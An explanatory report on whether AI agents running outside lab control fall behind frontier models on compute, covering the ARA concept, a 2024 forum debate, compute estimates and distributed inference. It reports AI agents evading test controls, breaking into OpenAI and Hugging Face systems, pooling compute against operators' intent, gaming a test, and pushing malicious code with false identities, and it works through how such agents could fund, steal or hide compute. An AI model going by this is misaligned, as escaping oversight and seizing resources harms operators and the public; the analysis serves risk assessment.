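# Why self-improving AI agents outside the labs fall behind on compute, and what could close the gap

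## The argument that escaped AI agents fall behind

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that works towards a goal over many steps, such as searching the web, writing and running code, checking the result and trying again. Nearly all agents run on computers that a company controls, and the company can switch them off. AI safety researchers have worried for several years about agents that run on computers their developers do not control and that answer to no operator. They often call these "rogue agents". "Outside agents" is a plainer name, because it describes where the agents run and leaves open how they got there.

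How much an escaped AI agent matters depends partly on how capable it is compared with other systems running at the same time. According to a well-known argument, it will soon fall behind. The agent has to hide and has little computing power, while laboratories keep training new models on vastly more, so newer systems will overtake it however capable it was when it escaped. This argument combines several claims about hardware, research and copying, and some are better supported than others.

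### An agent on rented machines

Suppose that someone, or the agent itself, has copied a model's weights onto machines rented from a cloud company. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A large model may have a trillion of them, but they can be stored as a big file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without permission from the lab that made it.

The rented machines let this agent run inference, which means using a trained model to produce output. With inference, the agent can write, plan, program and earn money. If it rents more machines, it can run more copies of itself. None of this makes any copy more capable, because the weights don't change.

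Changing the weights requires a training run, which is far more expensive than running the model. A model reads and writes text in fragments of words called tokens. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Training also involves a very large number of tokens. Training a model on 20 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as using it to write 60 trillion. An agent with a few rented machines can get a great deal of work done on a budget that would cover only a negligible part of such a training run.

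An escaped agent can also improve itself in ways that take less compute. It can fine-tune itself, which means adjusting its existing weights with a modest amount of further training, or it can improve its scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools and memory. People disagree about how much these methods would help.

Compute means computing power as a quantity. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, including those the labs have not released. Our agent may start at the frontier, if somebody leaked a lab's newest weights, or behind it, if it runs on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). The agent's lag is how long ago the frontier was at the agent's current level. If the labs train better models over the next year and the agent doesn't improve, its lag grows by a year.

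### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The idea of an agent that keeps itself going has a standard definition. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wrote it for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was formerly known as ARC Evals. They named the ability autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

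- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- set up its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left breaking out of a lab off the list of conditions, so that the threshold would still be useful if the weights had already been leaked or stolen. The list also doesn't require an agent to keep pace with the labs. Self-improvement in this sense can be as modest as better scaffolding, so an agent could meet every condition while falling further behind the frontier each month.

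ARA began as a capability that researchers tried to measure. The METR team built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models of early 2023, and gave each agent twelve tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was fine-tuning a small open model to handle longer texts. When a model refused a task, the testers overwrote the refusal to measure ability rather than willingness. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to write a deceptive email to a student who had agreed to take part, but it researched a different person with the same name.

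The team chose tasks they thought were easier than real replication, so failure on them was good evidence that these agents were far from capable of ARA. Failure was weak evidence about later models, and the team warned that it gave no assurance about the next generation. Black, Stickland and colleagues later broke autonomous replication into component abilities in *RepliBench* and built a larger set of tests from them.

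ARA began as a measure but also came to be used as a "threat model", meaning a worked-out account of how harm could come about. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) presents it this way, with twelve benchmark tasks attached. That reading has some basis in the original. Kinniment and colleagues asked what an ARA-capable system might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, and they thought the copies might train more advanced successors. They did not ask what the successors would be trained on, or how they would compare with whatever the labs had built by then.

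### The exchange of May 2024

Charbel-Raphael Segerie raised that question publicly in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. He complained that people had neglected autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a danger in its own right, and he wanted a non-proliferation treaty. He worked on the post at CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris.

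Segerie started by comparing what an agent earns with what its chip costs to rent. If a chip that runs AI models rents for a dollar an hour, an agent has to earn that much consistently. If it can, each copy covers its rent and has money left over for new copies, and the population grows exponentially until it reaches some limit. He expected growth to level off, but thought that by then nobody could get rid of the agents at an acceptable cost, because a single surviving copy could start the spread again.

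From there he reasoned by natural selection. Copies that are better at surviving last longer, so over time the population drifts towards greater ability and towards goals that favour survival. If the agents could adapt fully, including by hiding and resisting shutdown, he put a 60% probability on this becoming an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control. He did not expect the first such agents to kill everyone, because they would probably be rather dumb and society might well stop them if they caused enough trouble. He was frightened of the next generation, and could not say whether it was six months or five years away.

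The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that he thought the opposite. He argued that such agents would live at the fringes of society, fending off people trying to find them and shut them down. Meanwhile, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading labs were improving their models, with far less compute, or become irrelevant. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would also have to fool the police and anyone else who might notice. Ngo allowed that a superintelligence could do all of this, but he thought the worry was overrated for models at or slightly above human level. He added that labs and their customers would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some of them on very sensitive work, and that any of those might be misaligned too.

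Ngo added that ARA was introduced mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracks more serious dangers and is easier to measure. He said that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the METR report, had expressed regret to him about how much people were treating ARA as a threat model.

The reply works because Segerie's argument depends most on agents having time to evolve, and selection is slow. If an agent needs several years to evolve into something frightening, and the labs overtake it in the first year, it will face many better systems by the time it gets there. Ngo compared the agents to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing towards something worse than nuclear weapons. That programme could be a problem, but it would always be the smaller one, and it would fall further behind as the two leaders advanced.

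When other commenters pressed him, he said that, given the compute penalty, an outside agent could keep up only if it were extremely good at replicating or improving itself, or if the labs slowed down a great deal. He didn't think a slowdown would help outside agents much, because a world able to organise one could also throttle them. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, doubted that throttling outside agents would be as easy as slowing down the labs.

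Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the METR report, took a position between the two sides. He argued that outside agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. He also said it would be surprising if such agents could compete with legitimate companies that had many more chips, unless the labs faced a slowdown or some similar obstacle. The two views are compatible. Segerie conceded that some of his wording had gone too far, but he still held that the loss of control might be permanent.

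### Five premises

Ngo made his case in a forum comment and had no need to lay out every step. The argument needs five premises:

1. Outside agents get little compute, next to what a leading lab has.
2. The compute they do get is poor for training, because it is scattered, and a large training run needs many chips that exchange data all the time.
3. Progress in AI needs compute, and clever ideas can't take its place for long.
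4. Outside agents cannot simply copy the frontier, by getting hold of the newest weights or in any other way.
5. The labs keep moving.

The conclusion is that the gap grows. An outside agent has little compute, badly suited to training, and no substitute for it, so it improves slowly on its own. If it also can't copy the labs, it falls further behind as they keep improving. The argument holds even if the agent keeps improving, as long as it does so more slowly than the labs. An agent that starts level with the frontier and improves at a quarter of the labs' pace is a year and a half behind after two years.

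A growing gap doesn't show that outside agents are harmless. The damage an agent can do depends on its absolute abilities and on how well its targets defend themselves, and its abilities don't shrink when a lab trains a better model. North Korea's weapons, for example, are far behind America's but still dangerous. To conclude that outside agents are harmless, we would also have to assume that the better models protect everyone against the worse ones. Ngo was ranking dangers in his comment, and he didn't make that assumption.

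The effect on an outside agent's lag also depends on which premise fails. With more compute, or compute better suited to training, the lag would grow more slowly. If the agent could copy frontier models, its lag would never get much longer than the delay between a new model and its copy, however bad the agent was at research. And if the labs stopped advancing, even an agent that improved very slowly would gain on them.

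People in the 2024 thread objected to several of these points, but nobody worked the objections through. One commenter suggested that agents good enough at hacking might end up with more compute than the labs. Another asked why such agents would do research when they could steal the labs' results. Segerie remarked that open-source developers were somewhat behind on compute but not so far behind on technique, and that if technique or data turned out to be the bottleneck, the compute gap would no longer be reassuring.

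More recently, Tom's Hardware concluded from Anthropic's own discussion of self-improving AI that compute is ultimately the limiting factor, constrained by chip production, power grids and the links between chips. If compute limits the richest labs, it should limit an agent with a small fraction of their hardware much sooner. But shortages of chips and power also slow the labs, which slightly weakens the premise that they keep advancing.

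So far, the labs' own accounts suggest that they are speeding up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026 the company polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have with no AI. These are people's estimates of their own output, and four times the output need not mean four times the progress. Still, a lab with such assistants is harder to keep up with than the labs of 2024 were. An outside agent is itself this kind of assistant, but it has far less hardware for testing ideas.

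The premise about copying looks less secure than it did in 2024. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that attackers could download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and run it themselves. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, had said that the company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year. Tang has an interest in promoting his company's models, but if open models trail the frontier by months, an outside agent can download a better successor instead of training one.

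### Leaving a test and running independently

This was all speculation in 2024, when agents could barely complete a phishing email, but by the summer of 2026 they were breaking into real companies.

The best-known case began inside OpenAI, which was testing several models for hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, which OpenAI had never planned to release, did most of this. The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Through the board, they pooled the work and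 computing power of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and quarantined the model's weights. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) added that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. It also stopped the test runs. It could do all this because it still controlled both the weights and the runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three occasions on which a Claude model gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth in a later assessment. Its evaluation partner had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error gave them one. Each case involved single instances working alone for between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the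 assigned exercise. Common Dreams quoted the company's statement that Claude had not exfiltrated itself (copied its own weights out) in any of the first three.

In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent used false identities to press for approval, which a human maintainer refused. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) counted at least four such disclosures within a month.

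Headlines said that the agents had escaped, but the neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026), thought that such language makes the problem of control harder than it already is. The word also covers two different events. An agent that leaves a test environment is still a process that a lab or tester started, and it ends when they stop it. An agent that runs independently has its weights on machines the lab can't reach and has to find its own compute. The argument that outside agents fall behind applies only to agents that run independently. An agent that stays inside a lab and misuses the lab's hardware has no shortage of compute.

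METR has separately studied the case inside the labs. In a video on the study, Rob Wiblin reported its finding that AI models at all four companies examined had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments in pursuit of their own goals. He also reported that they were still comically bad at important parts of the job.

None of the incidents above involved an agent sustaining itself on its own weights outside a lab. The closest examples come from staged tests. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, instructed agents to break into weakly defended computers and leave a working copy of a model behind. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The researchers had told the agents which machines to attack. Claude and GPT models have no access to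 their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* cited the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many of these test environments to soft jelly and knew of no case outside tests.

Five months later, on 12 October, Anthropic published experiments with small models that could run on cheap household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the separate steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version. Anthropic expected small models to manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could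 soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* added that broad autonomous spread was not imminent. The researchers imagined one possible form as a slow "digital slime mold" spread across insecure hardware. An agent like that would start far behind the frontier, on about the worst hardware for training, but it might still be very hard to get rid of.

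## How much compute an outside agent could obtain

The first premise is that outside agents get much less compute than a leading lab. It holds if the compute ratio, which is the lab's compute divided by the agents', is large. Researchers know the lab's compute fairly well. They have no measurements of the agents' compute, because nobody has found such an agent, so every estimate starts from what these agents might earn or steal.

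### The labs' half of the ratio

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak 8-bit operations (quick, low-precision arithmetic) per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so it overstates the usable computing power of anyone whose chips are scattered.

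Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take some months to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number actually running at about 16 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this the five largest American developers were using:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
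|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together the five had about 6.1 million, under 40% of the compute running at the time. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models or the systems that choose what people see on social media.

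The OpenAI figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company has published how much electrical power its data centres draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the power figures to estimate the number of chips, then checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025 and got a broadly similar answer.

These numbers go out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent the year before. If its compute quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, it will end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026,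 against $433 million in all of 2023. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reported that the company has committed to $895.4 billion of further spending, with $70 billion due within twelve months.

The world's supply of compute is growing too, though more slowly than the leaders' share of it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. If an outside agent had a fixed stock of chips, its share of the world's compute would therefore shrink every quarter.

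### What a copy has to earn

Segerie's comparison between an agent's earnings and its rent can be written down as a formula. Call what a copy earns per GPU-hour (one AI chip running for one hour) *w*, and what that hour costs *c*. Suppose the agents put all their earnings into rent and pay by the month, and that each month people find and shut down a share *s* of their machines, along with whatever those machines had earned. Then the number of chips the agents run changes every month by a factor of

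(1 − *s*) × *w* ÷ *c*

and the population grows only if this is above 1. The earnings in *w* are an average over every hour, including the hours that go on failed jobs, looking for work and staying hidden.

Small differences in the margin greatly change how fast a population of agents grows. With rent at $2.74 and earnings at $3.01, a margin of about 10%, a population that nobody disturbs triples in a year. That is too slow to keep up with OpenAI, whose compute has been quadrupling; keeping pace would take a margin of about 12%. With a margin of 1%, the population would grow by only 13% in a year. If people shut down 5% of the machines each month, a 5% margin would only cover replacing them.

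The margin should be thin because anybody can run the same business lawfully, as one commenter on Segerie's post pointed out. A company can rent chips, run agents on them and keep the profit, and it can profit by renting more as long as the agents earn more than their rent. But as companies expand, the added supply of agents lowers the price of their work, and the added demand for chips raises rents. The expansion stops when earnings equal rent, and an operator with ordinary costs then breaks even.

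An outside agent pays more for compute than an ordinary customer because it can't sign a long contract in its own name and buys too little to get a discount. Even rich buyers pay extra at short notice. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but when demand outran supply it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity that cost significantly more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Small customers have also paid more than large ones. SpaceX cut its prices for smaller clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which brought them closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google had been getting, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

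An outside agent will have many lawful competitors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Someone on LessWrong, a discussion forum close to the AI safety field, compared this with having sole access to GPT-3 in 2011, which could probably have made its owner a millionaire because nothing else could write like it. Anyone who built a business on GPT-3 today would lose to competitors using far better models.

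Rents have risen, as the argument predicts. Between January and the autumn of 2026, the cost of renting an H100 rose 35%, and the cost of renting an H200, a version with more memory, rose 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April of that year.

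Earnings are harder to fit into this picture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion and its spending on serving customers at $2.4 billion. That is nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost, far above break-even. Anthropic can earn this margin because few companies have a model that good, and it needs the margin to fund research on the next one. An agent running on leaked frontier weights would have no research bill, so it could charge much less than the lab and still easily meet the growth condition, if customers would buy from a seller they knew nothing about.

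The competition argument is strong for an agent running on an open-weight model, which any company may serve, but much weaker for one that has just left a lab with the newest weights. The second agent's advantage wouldn't last long, though. Anthropic said in September that its Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and a price cut like that takes customers from anyone still selling the older model.

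Crime offers another way out, because lawful companies don't compete to commit fraud. Other criminals do, however, and they can use the same models.

### What $100 million a year would buy

Suppose a group of outside agents spends $100 million a year renting GPUs. At $2.50 an hour, renting one H100 for a year costs $21,900, so the group can rent about 4,600 of them year-round. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 370 times as many, which gives a compute ratio of 370.

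The assumed rent is a little low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October, and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At the advertised price, the same budget rents about 3,200 chips, and the ratio rises to around 525. Comparing spending instead of chips gives a similar ratio, since Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to almost $40 billion a year, or 400 times that budget.

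The ratio of 370 compares total compute, but only the compute used for research and training moves the frontier, and labs use a large part of theirs to serve customers. OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly even, according to Epoch AI, which would lower the ratio to about 190. (At Anthropic, two-thirds or more went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.) But the outside agents would also have to use some of their 4,600 chips to earn the rent. If they used half for that, the ratio would return to 370.

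OpenAI's growth makes a bigger difference. The same 4,600 chips would be about 1/1,500 of the 7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI may have by the end of 2026. To stay at 1/370, the agents would have to quadruple their compute in a year, which would mean raising their income to $400 million if rents stayed constant.

By the standards of organised crime, $100 million is a large sum but not an absurd one. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransomware victims worldwide paid more than $1 billion in 2023 and about $800 million in 2024. Many gangs shared that money, and they had wages and other costs to pay. If outside agents took over the entire trade at its 2023 level and spent all the revenue renting H100s, they could run about 46,000 of them. That would have been about 1/37 of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and it would be about 1/150 of 7 million.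 Fraud of all kinds is a larger business than ransomware, so this isn't an upper limit, but it gives an idea of how much crime it would take to bring the ratio below 100.

### Stolen computing time

An agent that steals its compute pays no rent, so *c* in the growth condition falls to almost nothing. The competition argument then no longer applies, because lawful rivals can't undercut an agent with almost no costs. The remaining limits on its growth are how much compute there is to steal and how soon the owners notice.

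Those two limits are connected, because the computers people leave unguarded tend to be worth little. A server with eight H100s rents for about $190,000 a year at October's prices, so an owner who loses the use of one has a strong reason to find out why. The owner of an idle home computer loses little when something else uses it, and may not notice for months. As rents rise, owners of good chips have more reason to watch them.

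Past botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, show that even hundreds of thousands of machines can provide little useful compute. The Mirai botnet of 2016 had around 600,000 devices at its peak, but they were mostly devices such as cameras and home routers, which can't run a useful language model. Smominru, a botnet that mined cryptocurrency, is a better guide because its operators were selling raw computing time. The security company Proofpoint reported in early 2018 that Smominru had infected more than 526,000 Windows machines and was earning about $8,500 a day. That would be enough to rent about 140 H100s at $2.50 an hour each.

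Income from mining understates how useful the machines could be to an AI agent, because some hardware is bad at mining. A more generous estimate assumes half a million infected computers, each with a graphics card a tenth as powerful as an H100. Together they would equal 50,000 H100s, or about 1/35 of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Very few real botnets could come near this, since most office computers and servers have no such card. The cards would also be linked by ordinary internet connections, which are far too slow for normal training.

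Thieves can also steal access to a lab's models instead of hardware. GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about 600000* describes one such theft, which is worrying because METR's staff work on such risks professionally. At October's prices, $600,000 rents about 25 H100s for a year. The stolen credits probably used less hardware than that, because a lab charges well above its own costs. They also run the lab's model on the lab's machines, so the lab can quickly cancel them, and an agent that relies on them still depends on its developer.

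### Scale and visibility

The more compute a group of outside agents holds, the easier the group is to notice. OpenAI's data centres draw a little over one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so the 4,600 chips in the $100 million example would need about 5 megawatts, as much as roughly 4,000 American homes. A cloud company would also know who its $100 million customers are, and tax authorities and banks would take an interest in them too.

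Splitting the same compute into many small holdings makes each one less conspicuous, but it costs more per chip, takes more effort to manage, and makes the chips much less useful for training. Theft involves a similar tradeoff. If an agent takes a third of a data centre's capacity, paying customers will complain within the hour. Taking 1% may be mistaken for a fault or an accounting error, but at a site with 300,000 H100-equivalents it yields only 3,000.

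In the 2024 discussion, Greenblatt said that outside agents would be able to use vast amounts of fairly skilled labour, more than any human organisation has had. Ngo answered that, as with chips, the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He thought it was hard to stop crime but relatively easy to stop agents paying for compute. Greenblatt doubted that the payments would be so easy to stop.

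The trade-off does not set a fixed limit, because it depends on how hard people are looking. OpenAI's test agents pooled their computing power in July 2026 on machines that OpenAI was paying for and had every right to inspect. Monitoring compute is different from knowing what it is being used for, and even OpenAI, which had a great deal to lose, was bad at the latter.

### The one-per-cent forecast

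In August 2026, a LessWrong post restated Ngo's case now that the agents existed. Its author thought that readers newly worried by another recent post there, which warned about computer worms driven by small AI models, should know the older arguments.

Much of the restatement is about economies of scale. Frontier companies already use a double-digit percentage of all AI compute and may use more than half within a few years. They also have capable staff and institutional backing. Like Ngo, the author didn't expect even a newly escaped frontier model to catch up, and added that many of the models already deployed would be working on computer security. The hardware that runs frontier models well is also valuable, so its owners guard it. If an agent openly took over a data centre, the owner could switch everything off, reset it and start again. An agent could try to avoid notice by taking only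 a little compute, but that would limit what it could do.

The author loosely forecast from this that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's AI inference compute at any one time, and that they will not advance the frontier of model capabilities. The author said the forecast could fail if the frontier companies neglected the security of their own systems, or if something stopped them from using their best models to defend everyone else.

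One per cent of inference compute is still a lot. If half of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were doing inference, which was roughly the split at OpenAI, then 1% of that half was 80,000. This is 17 times the holding in the $100 million example and about 1/22 of OpenAI's compute, and renting it at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $1.75 billion a year. The forecast could therefore come true even if outside agents held far more than they could plausibly afford. It implies that these agents won't matter only because it also claims they won't move the frontier, which depends on what they can do with the chips.

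People who think outside agents would be hard to eliminate haven't claimed that they would get a much larger share. Wijk argued in 2024 that many GPUs, both gaming cards and data-centre chips, were scattered around the world untracked, and that keeping agents away from all of them would take extraordinary measures. In the same comment, he said he was not predicting that agents would get 5% of all GPUs. He expected the world to be able to shut them out of most of the supply, and the agents' position to worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully.

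Companies outside the big five own 29% of AI compute, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents based on chips sold, excluding gaming cards. Smuggling can also move large numbers of chips to places where governments don't want them. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 differ by an amount consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. These smuggling operations have companies, warehouses and willing buyers, so they are closer to an upper limit for an outside agent than to a typical case. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, in The Business Times, reported that in November the US government began to require permission for shipments of advanced chips to four South-East Asian countries, and announced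 a clampdown on data centres that rent restricted chips to Chinese firms. Rules aimed at Chinese firms would not automatically apply to an AI agent, but they make it more normal for data centres to ask who their customers are.

Commenters on the August post raised other doubts. One objected that bulk discounts don't matter if agents steal their compute, and another that attackers get their resources free while defenders have to pay. Someone who works in computer security estimated that at least two in three companies could not keep out a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, and named hospitals among the worst. He admitted that his view was biased, because customers tend to call him when somebody is already breaking in. Hospitals also have few H100s, so their poor security has little effect on the compute ratio. The author accepted that small models could spread on poor hardware,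 but replied that they could not train or improve there fast enough to matter at the frontier.

Every estimate so far assumes that good chips are hard to steal. An agent that was very good at hacking could overturn these estimates by taking over whole data centres. Since 2024 the computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and by June 2025 the largest site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An agent that held such a site for one week would get more GPU-hours than $100 million buys in a year. SpaceX has been aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, which is not far short of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

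When a commenter described an agent seizing one data centre after another, the author called that level of ability too extraordinary to be credible. Labs keep offline copies of their weights, and their defenders could restart from those once the owners had reset the machines. The author conceded that a model in training that was better than every other model might take over its own lab's clusters and continue from there, but said the post was mostly about agents behind the frontier.

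That concession narrows the forecast a good deal. For an agent on an open-weight model, facing defenders with better models, a compute ratio in the hundreds or thousands is a reasonable guess. For a frontier model with exceptional hacking skills, the ratio depends on how long it could keep the compute it took. A large training run takes weeks or months, and the agent would have to stop the building's owners from cutting the power throughout.

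## Running and training models on scattered hardware

The compute ratio is based on the number of chips, but scattered chips are less useful than the same number in one building because internet links are hundreds or thousands of times slower than links inside a data centre. The second premise is that these slow links make an outside agent's compute poor for training. The effect depends on the kind of training, and it is much smaller for running a finished model than for training a new one.

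### Fitting the model into memory

A chip needs the model's weights in fast memory to generate text. Each weight normally takes 16 bits, or two bytes, but people often round weights to 8 or 4 bits, which loses some quality. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 2 terabytes at 16 bits, 1 terabyte at 8 bits, or half a terabyte at 4 bits. A standard rented machine has eight H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. The trillion-weight model fits on one such machine at 4 bits, but needs two at 8 bits and four at 16. It also needs some memory for its cache, a running record of each conversation.

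The speed of the memory matters as well as its size. To write each token, a chip has to read all the weights that the token uses, so slow memory slows the writing however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Mendoza (2026), in *Raspberry Pi 5 cluster runs Qwen3-30B-A3B at 15 tokens/s on CPU*, describes how the company Hellomatik split a model with 30 billion weights across four Raspberry Pi boards, cheap computers about the size of a bank card, and got 15 tokens a second. The processors were stalled for about half of their cycles, and the developers concluded that memory was the limit. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 3 billion. If it had used all 30 billion, the boards would have had to read about ten times as much.

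Worse hardware is much slower. In household-device experiments it published in October, Anthropic ran a similarly sized model with 26 billion weights on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, and together they generated 0.39 tokens a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). That is about 39 times slower than the four Raspberry Pis. At this speed, a 1,000-token email takes 43 minutes. In a day the boxes generate about 34,000 tokens, which a model that reasons at length can use up on one hard problem.

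### Passing tokens from machine to machine

When a model is too big for one machine, the usual approach over slow links is a pipeline, in which each machine holds a few consecutive layers. Every token passes through the machines in order, and each machine sends the next one a list of numbers called activations. The activations for a single token are quite small, although people sometimes argue that they are too bulky for a large model to run outside a tightly linked cluster.

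A commenter in the 2024 thread worked through an example. He assumed a model with 10 trillion weights at 8 bits each, which takes 10 terabytes, on 20 machines with eight H100s apiece. The model was 32,768 numbers wide, so at one byte per number each token sends about 32 kilobytes over each link. If a link carries 1 gigabyte a second, the most it can pass is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 30,500 tokens a second

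He halved this to 15,000 to be realistic. He also assumed that the model uses a quarter of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight, each token takes 5 trillion operations, or 250 billion for each of the 20 machines. At 15,000 tokens a second, every machine would run at just under a quarter of its peak speed. Inference often runs well below peak speed even in a data centre, so the commenter thought that links of 1 gigabyte a second would probably work, though he didn't think this was obvious.

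The limit of 30,500 doesn't depend on the number of machines or the total number of weights, because each link carries every token once, however long the pipeline is. The table shows what happens when the other assumptions change one at a time. The last column gives the share of the chips' peak speed in use when the system runs at half its limit.

| Assumption | Limit, tokens per second | Share of peak speed |
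|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 30,500 | 24% |
| Activations at 16 bits instead of 8 | 15,300 | 12% |
| A tenth of the weights active instead of a quarter | 30,500 | 10% |
| Links of 1 gigabit a second | 3,800 | 3% |
| Links of 60 megabits a second | 230 | 0.2% |

Link speed matters most by far because it varies much more than any other factor. A gigabyte a second, or 8 gigabits a second, is an ordinary data-centre connection. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, 160 H100s would produce about as much text as a couple of dozen ordinary chat sessions.

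The estimate leaves out delay. Signals between machines in one building take microseconds, but over the internet they take tens of milliseconds, however little data they carry. If each of 20 hops takes 50 milliseconds, a conversation gets one new token per second. The machines can work on other conversations in the meantime, but to write 15,000 tokens a second they need 15,000 conversations open at once. The weights fill 10 of the machines' 12.8 terabytes of memory, which leaves less than 190 megabytes of cache for each conversation. That is enough for a few thousand tokens at best, but an agent partway through a long task may need to store a hundred thousand.

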